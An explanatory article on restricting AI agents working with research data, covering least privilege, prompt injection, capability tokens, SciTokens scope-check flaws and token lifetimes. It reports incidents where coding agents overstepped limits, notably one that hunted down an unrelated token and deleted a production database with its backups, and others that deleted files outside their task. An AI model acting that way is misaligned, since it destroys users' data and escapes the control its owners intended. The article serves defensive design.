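# Limiting what AI agents can do to scientific data: permissions, budgets, hard stops, reversible writes and escalation

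## What does it mean to limit an AI agent's authority over scientific data?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a chat assistant, which only returns text, an agent also reads files, runs programs, submits jobs to a computing cluster and changes data, often with nobody watching each step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pattern as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. Scientists have begun to give agents this kind of work. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web gateway where agents write, submit and repair scientific workflows on shared clusters, including workflows for studying brain recordings and reconstructing black hole images.

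An agent's authority is everything it can do with its tools and credentials, whether or not the task needs it. A credential is a key, token or certificate that a service accepts as proof of permission. Limiting that authority means setting up controls outside the model so that certain actions fail or wait for a person's approval, whatever the model attempts.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher keeps 4,000 EEG recordings on a university cluster, a large set of computers that many research groups share. EEG (electroencephalography) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each recording takes up 500 MB, for a total of 2 TB. The researcher asks an agent to redo the quality control by finding dead electrodes and stretches spoiled by movement, deciding whether each recording is usable, and updating the single summary table that the lab's later analyses use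 to select recordings.

### From the model's output to a changed file

Suppose the agent has judged recording 0137 unusable and has to mark it so in the summary table. The model cannot open the file itself because it only produces text. The program that runs the model, called the host, has given it the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. The model outputs a structured request with the name of a file-writing tool, the path of the table and the line to write. The host runs the matching code, which asks the operating system to open the table for writing. The operating system checks the process's user account against the table's permissions and opens the file. The code writes the line to disk, and the host adds a confirmation to the model's next input, which the model uses to choose its next step.

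Such a request is a tool call, which Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* as any request passing through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. In their account, the model only proposes an action, and the surrounding system must decide whether to allow it. They also distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether policy permits the particular action. When the agent edits the summary table, the operating system determines both from the user account alone. It has no information about the task or about whether recording 0137 really is unusable.

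On a research cluster, that account is usually the researcher's own. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, from the University of Southern California's computing centre, describes this arrangement. In the gateway built by Thareja and colleagues, every process in a session, including any agent, runs under the user's identity and uses the user's token for the scheduler, the software that queues jobs. They consider this a safeguard because the agent gains no privileges that the user lacks and the facility can trace every job to a person. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds that person responsible for everything the agent does, as if they had typed it themselves.

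The arrangement caps the agent at the user's privileges, and those exceed the needs of any one task by a wide margin:

| | What the quality control needs | What the researcher's account also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Read 4,000 files | Overwrite, rename or delete them |
| Quality-control results | Create files in one new folder | Write anywhere in the home directory, including the agent's own settings |
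| Summary table | Replace one file | Change other tables in the lab's shared folder |
| Other people's data | Nothing | Open colleagues' files, and the list that links participants' codes to their names |
| Computing | Enough jobs to go through 2 TB once | Spend the whole group's allocation; cancel the researcher's other jobs |
| Network | A connection to the model | Upload files elsewhere; log in to other machines with stored keys |

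The CHPC, which runs the University of Utah's research clusters, tells users not to approve agent commands that could destroy something or reach other people's data. Thareja and colleagues add confirmation prompts that, by default, require the user to approve every workflow submission and any write outside the workflow and data directories. Edits inside those directories need no approval, so if the EEG researcher kept the raw recordings in the data directory, the agent could change them without confirmation.

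### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is worth following even when nobody is attacking. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have done the harm. For the EEG agent, least privilege means removing the right-hand column of the table, whether at the level of the account, the tool or the single call. But nobody knows what an agent needs until somebody states the task. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a phone app, whose developer can list its permissions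 once because its purpose is fixed. In their example, a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in a software project's tracker, so the agent needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may hold text from strangers.

Complete mediation is another of the eight principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. They distrusted guards who rely on a remembered answer, since the permission may have changed. They also wanted the guard to work from a list of what is permitted, because an omission then causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices. Omitting something from a list of what is forbidden would allow access unnoticed. With agents, it is hard to say where the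 check should happen. An agent that may run shell commands can write a short script that opens all 4,000 recordings and start it with one tool call. A check on tool calls would run once for that script, while a check in the file system would run each time a recording is opened. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the right place for the check as an open research problem.

A permission check can also pass when it should fail. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to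 write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He preferred to give a program a capability, a token that both identifies one file and authorizes writing to it. An AI agent is in the compiler's position whenever it uses a researcher's account to act on someone else's suggestion.

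Language-model agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text in data or tool output that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The text might sit in a comment field of an EEG file or in the readme of a dataset from another lab. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is hard to fix. A database can be built to keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in the model enforces that separation. David C therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used a public competition to measure how often these attacks succeed. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts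 against 13 models, mostly from 2025, and every model was vulnerable to some of them. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a forecast of attacks in ordinary use.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

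The easiest precaution is to write "never modify the raw recordings" in the agent's instructions. This will prevent many mistakes, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that even training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and context. An instruction in a prompt gives no stronger a guarantee.

A low error rate can also make a breach likely over a long run. Suppose the agent breaks the rule on one recording in 1,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one breach in 4,000 recordings is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98%, and the expected number of damaged files is four. At one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 4%. Some labs might accept that, but few could test an agent often enough to know that its rate was that low. The errors are also probably not independent, because an agent that misreads the file layout will probably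 misread it every time. A run could therefore realistically damage no files or thousands of them.

Extra wording in the prompt does little against hostile text. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests Spotlight, one of a family of prompt-level defences that mark outside content as data so that the model can tell it from instructions. With Spotlight, the share of successful attacks fell from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but rose from 17.4% to 17.5% for Kimi K2.5. Models also rarely refuse such attacks explicitly. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, no model did so in more than 1.0% of attacked runs, while a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average.

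By contrast, if file permissions let the agent's account only read the recordings, the operating system rejects any write, whether it came from a bug, a misunderstanding or an injected command. This holds only if the agent cannot change the permissions. On most clusters, a file's owner can mark it read-only and later remove the mark, so an agent running as the owner can do the same. Saltzer and Schroeder excluded such features from their definition of protection. They granted that preventing mistakes may leave deliberate acts as the likely cause of any breach, but held that it provides no security. An instruction in a prompt is not protection by this definition either.

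David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the agent has, and to constrain those tools with deterministic safeguards outside the model. But these safeguards don't encode the purpose of the agent's work, so a permission to update the summary table allows wrong verdicts as well as right ones. A lab needs both safeguards and instructions, because it can define good quality control for the agent only in the instructions.

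### What is particular to scientific data

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and denial of use to authorized users. Each takes a form specific to research.

Modification is most serious for raw data, the original measurements, because they may be impossible to record again. Nobody can record an infant's brain activity at six months once the child is two, or a patient's brain activity before an operation that has already happened. Derived data, the files computed from the measurements, can be replaced as long as the raw data and the code survive. The EEG agent's results and the summary table are both derived, although rebuilding the table may be laborious if people have corrected entries by hand.

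An agent can release data just by reading it. When it opens a file, the host may send the contents to the model, which often runs on a company's servers. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* notes that code and data go to the remote provider even when the agent runs on the user's own computer. Participants in an EEG study, however, may have consented to storage at one university only. Harvard's rules, described in the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, bar researchers from using a cloud agent on data classified above public unless their school has a contract with the provider. The same handbook places most unpublished research data above that level. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, restricts tools on its cluster that send prompts, data or even metadata to outside servers. Read access to human data held under agreements therefore needs as much thought as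 write access.

An agent can deny researchers the use of a system by using up their computing allocation or stalling a shared machine. Research groups share a fixed amount of computing time, and thousands of people may share the file system. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy lists large numbers of unintended jobs and unexpected consumption of resources among the risks. USC CARC adds that one badly placed job can slow a login node, the machine through which users reach the cluster, for hundreds of people. These problems are worse because an agent issues commands faster than its user can read them, as Purdue RCAC points out.

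The 1975 scheme does not cover two further hazards, because every access involved may be authorized. The first is that an error early in a pipeline can affect every later result. Thareja and colleagues describe an EEG workflow, built by an agent from a single request, that processes data from each of 24 subjects and combines them into one group result on the brain's response to faces. The final run finished all 127 jobs in 5 minutes 40 seconds without a failure, but a step that dropped the wrong electrode in every subject could have finished just as cleanly. The fault would then be in the group result, where it is much harder to see. In the invented archive, a threshold slightly too strict might reject an extra 5% of recordings, or 200 files. If most of them came from restless children, every later comparison between children and adults would be biased. The second hazard is repeated analysis.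 Results lose their statistical validity when a person or agent analyses the same data again and again until a finding appears.

### Four questions that limits answer

Permissions determine which data an agent may read or change. In the EEG run, the agent may read the recordings, write to one new folder and replace one table. These permissions don't limit how much the agent uses. If it reads the whole 2 TB archive three times, it moves 6 TB without opening a forbidden file. A budget, which is a cap on something countable such as steps, hours, money or data volume, would stop it at some point after the first full read.

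The lab also has to decide when a run must stop, which is separate from setting permissions and a budget. An agent can spend all night retrying one corrupt recording without making progress, while staying within its permissions and well below its budget. To catch this, the lab needs a progress test, which measures whether recent steps have brought the task closer to completion. It also needs a hard stop, a condition under which software outside the agent suspends or ends the run.

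The last question is what the agent should do when it is unsure. Suppose 60 recordings come from an older amplifier and their electrode labels match nothing in the documentation. The agent could guess, which does little lasting harm if the change is a reversible write, meaning the researcher can undo it completely from a copy the agent cannot alter. Or it could escalate, which means suspending the action and passing the decision to a named person. Here that person is probably whoever ran the older amplifier, and one answer from them would settle the labels for all 60 recordings.

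## What has gone wrong when agents could do more than their task required?

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, when nobody knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account after the recovery in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

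### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch (roughly, login details that did not match what a service expected). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of disk storage.

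The agent needed permission from Railway for that, so it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent one command, volumeDelete, to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the service instructions. The command deleted the volume that held the production database, which customers were using. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

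The newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms no longer had a record of. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

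Abdelwahab confirms that the agent's request carried a valid token with access to the whole account, "the maximum access possible", and that the API carried out the deletion at once. A person deleting the same volume in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab also reports that Railway recovered the database and all the customer's data. He mentions "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site for every customer, but doesn't say whether the restored data came from those. He writes that the volume's own backups only looked unavailable in the interface. Railway has since changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours (a soft delete), and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

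Other parts of the story still rest on Crane alone. Railway's servers can record which command arrived and with which token, but not what the agent was working on or why it deleted the volume. Abdelwahab repeats that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, but he probably heard this from his customer. The weakest evidence is the "confession" in Crane's title. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. This caution is justified because a model asked for reasons afterwards writes a plausible explanation, which may not match what produced the command.

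The two men also disagree about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could already be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments, but he may well be right that a token can't be limited to certain operations, such as domain changes. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens only by where they work, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user logs in to.

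### Bad judgement or missing limits?

One explanation of the incident is that the agent was at fault, because it guessed, went looking for a credential nobody had given it for this task, and did something destructive without asking. Crane puts most of the blame on the infrastructure. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls such cases tool failures, not agent failures. That conclusion suits his employer, Prisma, which makes database tools and published the piece on its blog. We can test the two explanations by changing one detail of the incident and asking whether PocketOS would still have lost its data.

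The agent's judgement was certainly a cause, because nothing would have happened if it had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked. But PocketOS had no dependable way to make it do so. The company was already paying for what Crane calls the flagship model and had written safety rules into the project's settings. The rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git is a version-control program, so the rule, read literally, did not cover storage volumes. A better-worded rule would have improved the odds, but it would still have been an instruction in a prompt, which the agent might not follow.

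Removing or restricting the token could have prevented the deletion even if the agent had behaved the same way. Without a token in the file, the deletion would have failed unless there was another usable credential elsewhere on the machine. A token limited to the staging environment would also have prevented it, because Railway would have refused a command to delete a production volume. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, which presumably belonged to the live service. A token limited to production would have suited that job but might still have allowed the deletion. Only a token limited to domain changes would clearly have suited the job and prevented the deletion.

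It is harder to judge whether a confirmation step would have helped. Crane wants destructive commands to require an approval that an agent can't give itself, such as one sent by text message. But the command identified the volume only by a long code, and a tired developer who also believed it was the staging volume might have approved it. To prevent that, the request would have had to say plainly that the volume held production data.

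The 48-hour delay passes the test most easily. It would not have stopped the agent from sending the command, but the data would have survived. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he would have had almost two days left to undo the deletion. Recent backups stored elsewhere under PocketOS's control would have worked nearly as well, losing only the changes made since the last backup. Both safeguards would work regardless of who sent the command or why. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard.

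The cause given in each reading is real, but the missing limits are more useful to act on, because Railway or PocketOS could have set them and relied on them. Madden still overstates his case, because the token did no harm in its file until an agent searched for it. An ordinary script that hit a credential mismatch would have stopped with an error message.

This habit of looking for a way round an obstacle also weakens one of Railway's remedies. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a dedicated interface with a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But the PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes Railway already offered and called the API directly. It could do so again wherever it can run commands and read a file containing a powerful token. In the EEG example, the researcher's home directory might hold a key to the department's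 long-term archive, left over from an old upload. Making the 4,000 recordings read-only on the cluster would then protect the copies there, but the agent could still delete the ones in the archive.

### Lecture notes and other lost files

In a milder case, in November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. The account comes from his own posts on X, quoted in NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. When he came back, he found a message from the agent saying that it had deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and his 2023 class notes "by accident". It had also found one wrong page reference, 485 for 484, but had not corrected it. Baude restored everything from the version history in Dropbox, which synchronised his files.

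Riley Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that neither the model nor the program through which it reached the files is public, so the cause of the deletions remains unknown. The agent still had more access than it needed, because correcting page numbers in old notes gave it no reason to touch this year's syllabus. Limiting it to one folder would have protected the syllabus. The 2023 notes were probably the ones Baude wanted updated. If so, the agent needed to change them, and only a rule that allowed editing but not deletion, or a spare copy, could have saved them.

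Claude may have had access to the version history that Cross credits with the recovery, although Cross describes it as well outside Claude's reach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent told Baude that he could recover the files through Dropbox himself or it would try again "from the browser pane". If that browser was logged in to his Dropbox account, the agent may have been able to reach the old versions too.

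Cross also describes a report from September 2026 that nobody has independently verified. A developer told an agent to change only a test copy of a project, and the agent deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, along with the project's local version history. The copy apparently contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder open onto another, so a path that seemed to lie inside the copy led to the originals. Symbolic links create the same risk on research clusters, where labs often use them to avoid duplicating large datasets. A scratch folder for the EEG agent might contain 4,000 links to the raw recordings in place of 2 TB of copies. A program that wrote its output through those links would overwrite the raw data.

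None of these losses involved scientific measurements. The closest cases are Baude's teaching files and a dissertation that, according to a secondhand story from Crane, Cursor deleted while its owner was looking for duplicate articles. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that research data are safe, because damage to them can take much longer to notice than a missing syllabus. A lab may not open an old recording for years, and if an agent alters a file without deleting it, the file still appears to be intact.

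### Kyoto University's 77 TB

The most recent example of a large loss of research files dates from 2021 and did not involve AI. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that a faulty backup program deleted about 34 million files, or 77 TB, from its supercomputer's storage between 14 and 16 December. The files belonged to 14 research groups, and the university could not restore four groups' files from backup.

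Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had supplied the system, explained the fault in a letter that The Stack translated. The backup script contained a command to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE's engineers renamed a variable in that command to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The shell, which executes the script, switched to the new version partway through. The new lines referred to a variable that the lines already executed had never set, so the command deleted files in the researchers' storage area instead of the log folder. HPE accepted "100% responsibility".

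The task required permission to delete old logs in one folder, but the script could delete any group's files, and a renamed variable was enough to make it do so. The age rule increased the risk to raw data because it deleted only files that researchers had not changed since 3 December, and raw data normally stay unchanged. All 4,000 EEG recordings would have qualified for deletion.

Kyoto also had backups that copied the damage. The system periodically synchronised the main storage with a second area and removed from the copy any files missing from the original. Where this ran after the deletion, the files could not be restored, according to the university's statement as translated in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data Because Of Hewlett Packard Japan* (2021). Other files had no backup. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research*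 reports that these amounted to 28 TB and that about 8 TB of research data was finally lost. The university's English notice does not give this breakdown. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* describes a remedy similar to Railway's, in which the backup now keeps deleted files for about a week. The university also replaced the faulty part of the program with a method that deletes nothing.

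At both Kyoto and PocketOS, a program had far more power to delete than its job required, and its deletions could reach the backups. Kyoto's loss involved no AI, which supports the infrastructure reading. The Kyoto script ran for 43 hours, deleting an average of about 220 files a second, so an alarm on unusual numbers of deletions could have saved most of the data. Such an alarm would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage.

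### Why these cases give no failure rate

Reported incidents can't show how likely an agent is to do this, because nobody knows how many times agents have worked on files or databases without harm. Ten reported deletions would mean one in 1,000 runs if there had been 10,000 runs, and one in a million if there had been ten million. The number of deletions is uncertain too. People hear about the dramatic ones and those whose victims choose to post about them, while a researcher who restores a folder from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone. Repeated reports of an incident aren't independent evidence either. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, files the PocketOS case under a press report, Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25". That day was a Saturday, and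 Crane's post of the 25th places the deletion on the day before. The cases do show which kinds of failure are possible and which limit was absent each time.

| Incident | Authority beyond the task | Missing limit | Did the data come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for managing domains could delete any volume in the account | A token restricted to domain changes; a delay before deletion through the API; recent backups off the volume | Yes, all of it according to Railway, but only after more than 30 hours |
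| Baude's teaching files, November 2026 | The agent could delete files, including a syllabus unrelated to the task | Access to one folder only; permission to edit without permission to delete | Yes, from Dropbox's version history |
| Developer's project files, September 2026 (unverified) | The agent could reach the originals through the test copy | A test copy with no links to the originals | Not reported |
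| Kyoto University, December 2021 (no AI) | A script for deleting old logs could delete any group's files | Deletion rights in the log folder only; backups that keep deleted files | In part; four of 14 groups had files that backups could not restore |

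## How can a credential be narrowed to one task and one set of files?

PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, but it could also delete any storage volume in the account. Physicists faced a similar problem years before AI agents, because their computing jobs run on thousands of machines that other institutions control. They adopted capability tokens, which are signed credentials that grant named operations instead of letting the holder act as a particular person. A lab can restrict an agent in the same way.

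### Credentials that impersonate a user

*SciTokens* (Withers, Bockelman and colleagues, 2018) describes how LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, ran its searches at the time. Analysing two weeks of data took about 2,500 days of processor time, so LIGO spread the work over many machines to finish within about a week. Because every job had to fetch data and send back results, the software copied one credential, a certificate identifying the researcher, to as many as 10,000 machines. The researcher also used this certificate to log in to LIGO's clusters. Anyone who stole it from one machine could act as the researcher until it expired, with access to all of that person's files and all LIGO data.

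An agent that runs as its user, as in PegasusAI Studio, has all of that user's access, even if no credential is stolen. With a capability token, a misled agent can misuse only the operations and folders that the token lists.

SciTokens builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give a website limited access to, say, their Dropbox account without handing over the password. It uses different credentials for different stages of a job. The researcher logs in with an identity token. Software on the submitting machine then requests a refresh token from a token server, which decides whether the researcher may have the requested access. The refresh token stays on the submitting machine, where the software uses it only to obtain short-lived access tokens. These access tokens are the only credentials sent to the machines doing the work.

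The scheme has worked at scale. *SciTokens* (Withers, Brown and colleagues, 2019) reports that 13 users of the Open Science Grid, a shared computing network in the United States, made almost two million uploads with such tokens in a year, across 60 sites. Those were ordinary jobs with predictable needs, so their permissions were easier to choose in advance than an agent's would be.

### What the token contains and how a server checks it

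A SciToken is a short text with a header, a set of named fields and a signature. Weitzel, Bockelman and colleagues (2019), in *Capability-Based Authorization for HEP*, print an example that lets its holder read one folder for 600 seconds. A token for the EEG agent could look like this, with invented names and times:

```
{
  "iss":   "tokens.university.example",
  "aud":   "eeg-storage.university.example",
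  "scope": "read:/eeg/raw write:/eeg/derived/qc",
  "iat":   1800000000,
  "exp":   1800003600,
  "jti":   "qc-run-0001"
}
```

The issuer (iss) is the token server, and the audience (aud) is the service that should accept the token. The scope lists the permitted operations and the folders where they apply. The times of issue (iat) and expiry (exp) are in seconds since the start of 1970, and they are 3,600 apart, so this token lasts one hour. The last field gives the token a unique name. The scope does not include the lab's shared summary table. The agent can write a new version in the qc folder, and the researcher can review it before replacing the old one.

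The token server computes the signature from the header and fields, using a private key that nobody else holds. The storage server has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. If the agent changed "read" to "write" in its own token, the signature would no longer match. When the agent asks to open recording 0137, the storage server makes four checks:

1. The signature is valid and comes from an issuer that the server trusts.
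2. The audience is this server.
3. The token has not expired.
4. The scope permits reading in a folder that contains the recording.

A request to overwrite the recording passes the first three checks and fails the fourth.

None of this requires a call to the token server. Withers and colleagues chose the format for that reason. Every worker machine in LIGO's file system checks tokens itself. If 10,000 machines each opened one file per second, a central service would have to answer 10,000 queries per second. Globus Auth, another service for access to scientific data, relies on a central service to validate its tokens.

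In practice, the set of files has to be one folder. A token that listed all 4,000 recordings by name would need about 23 characters for each, or 92 KB in total, and encoding would raise that to about 120 KB. Many web servers reject request headers larger than about 8 KB. The lab therefore has to keep each task's files in a folder that contains nothing else, which means moving the list that links participants' codes to their names out of /eeg/raw.

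In practice, tokens are often broader than the format requires. The scopes in LIGO's user guide include read:/ligo and read:/virgo, which each cover a whole collaboration's restricted data. The default token has the audience "ANY", so any service that trusts the issuer may accept it. The guide warns that this is insecure and explains how to request a narrower token, but two of the main routes to the data still require "ANY" because the files come from many distributed servers.

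### The token for /john that opened /johnathan

The fourth check failed in the SciTokens project's own Python library, according to the official advisory of 31 March 2026, which GCVE's *GHSA-w8fp-g9rh-34jh* (2026) reproduces. The library tested whether the requested path began with the same characters as the permitted path, so a token for /john also opened /johnathan, as the code in Mondoo's copy of the advisory shows. On shared storage with one folder per username, John could have read or changed Johnathan's files. OSV's *CVE-2026-32716* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and lists version 1.9.6 as the fix.

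In the EEG archive, the scope read:/eeg/raw would also have given access to a folder called /eeg/raw-identifiable. Numbered folders can make the problem worse. If the lab had put each recording in its own folder, numbered from 1 to 4,000 without leading zeros, a token for folder 1 would have given access to every folder whose number starts with 1, which is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 folders.

The correct method splits the permitted path and the requested path at the slashes and compares them one component at a time. The requested path must begin with all the components of the permitted path, in the same order.

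| Permitted path | Requested path | Text prefix | Path components |
|---|---|---|---|
| /john | /john/file | Allow | Allow |
| /john | /johnathan/file | Allow (wrong) | Refuse |
| /eeg/raw | /eeg/raw/0137.edf | Allow | Allow |
| /eeg/raw | /eeg/raw-identifiable/names.csv | Allow (wrong) | Refuse |

The project disclosed a second flaw on the same day, described in OSV's *GHSA-3x2w-63fp-3qvw* (2026). In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so the scope read:/anything/.. resolves to the top of the storage system. The library resolved the dots before comparing paths, so a token with this scope gave access to everything in it. Adding the dots to an existing token would break its signature, so an attacker would need an issuer to sign such a scope, perhaps one that lets users name their own subfolder. The remedy in CVELogic's *SciTokens has an Authorization Bypass via Path Traversal in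 Scope Validation* is to reject any scope that contains the two dots. The library has to check for them after decoding the text, since encoding can disguise them, and before resolving the path.

These flaws did not necessarily expose every server that accepts SciTokens, because by 2019 the project also had a separate C/C++ version, written for two widely used data services. Even a correct scope check compares only names, so a symbolic link from the qc folder to the raw recordings would get past it. The server has to find out where a link leads before it checks the scope, or refuse to follow links.

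### How Arvados writes its scopes

Arvados, an open-source platform for storing and analysing large scientific datasets, uses a final slash to prevent a scope for /john from also covering /johnathan. Arvados's *Securing API access with scoped tokens* defines a scope as a web request method, such as GET to read, POST to create or PATCH to update, and a path. A path without a final slash matches only itself, and a path with one matches only what lies below it. Arvados still compares text, but /johnathan doesn't begin with "/john/", so it doesn't match. This rule means a token needs two scopes to list all collections (Arvados's term for sets of files) and also open individual ones. If somebody forgets one of them, the agent gets a permission error, which is safer than giving it access to the wrong files.

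Arvados also separates permission to create from permission to update, while the EEG token above uses "write" for both. An agent whose only write permission is POST could add new collections of results without altering existing ones. If it has to update one collection, the administrator can name that collection in a PATCH scope. But permission to update also gives permission to read, because an empty PATCH request changes nothing and returns the stored record. A lab therefore could not use scopes alone to let an agent update participants' records without seeing them.

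Somebody has to set these limits deliberately. An ordinary Arvados token gives unlimited access to the user's account, and even the documentation's example of a narrowed token has no expiry date.

### How long should a token last?

A SciToken is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. A shorter lifetime leaves less time to use a stolen copy, but a long job then needs more renewals. The table compares two lifetimes for a 72-hour run over the EEG archive. It assumes, for illustration, that a thief copies 100 MB per second and that one renewal in 1,000 fails, independently of the others.

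| | One-hour token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible misuse | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Average time left, if theft is equally likely at any moment | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Recordings a thief could copy at most | 720 | All 4,000, in about 5.6 hours |
| Renewals during the run | 71 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one renewal fails | 6.9% | 0.2% |

A failed credential renewal can stop a job halfway, and Withers and colleagues name expired credentials as one reason scientific workflows fail. Software can prevent most of these failures by renewing early and trying again if the first attempt fails. HTCondor, the scheduler that LIGO uses, renews tokens before they expire and can put a job on hold until a new token is available. With automatic renewal, a lifetime of an hour or a few hours is usually better than a longer one. The sample tokens in LIGO's guide last three hours.

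HTCondor can also request separate tokens for fetching data, computing and saving results. A job that computes for 40 hours and saves for ten minutes then needs write access for only those ten minutes. An agent tends to alternate between reading and writing, so its work doesn't divide as easily into these stages. The lab could have the agent work in batches and let a program outside the agent request a write token at the end of each batch.

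Short token lifetimes matter more because the storage server checks tokens offline. If a researcher notices a problem and revokes an agent's access ten minutes after the token server issued a token, the token server will issue no more, but the storage server will still accept the one already in use. A one-hour token therefore works for another 50 minutes, and a 24-hour token for another 23 hours and 50 minutes. Withers and colleagues added revocation to their token server in 2019, but this doesn't remove the delay at the storage server. In the version that Weitzel and colleagues describe, XRootD, a widely used data server, reads a token's permissions once and keeps them until the token expires. A lab could shorten the delay by sending its storage servers a list of revoked tokens, but it would then have another system to maintain. Central validation can make revocation take effect at once,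 but access to the data then depends on the central service.

Short-lived access tokens offer little protection if the agent can get the refresh token, which may be valid for months, according to Weitzel and colleagues. LIGO offers "robot" credentials for automated analyses. After one interactive login, a token stays on the user's machine and can be used to get new access tokens without further approval. An agent running commands under the same account could probably use that token too, and request a wider scope than its task needs. A separate account or service that the agent can't read should therefore hold the refresh token and fix the scope in advance.

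### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent may start sub-agents to do parts of its work. Suppose the EEG agent divides the archive into 20 batches of 200 recordings and starts a sub-agent for each. If every sub-agent had a copy of the EEG agent's token, a sub-agent that misread a file or followed an injected instruction could overwrite all the others' results. The sub-agent for batch 7 needs a narrower token that allows it only to read /eeg/raw/batch-07 and write to /eeg/derived/qc/batch-07.

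Each step may keep or remove authority but never add any:

authority of the sub-agent ⊆ authority of the agent ⊆ authority of the researcher

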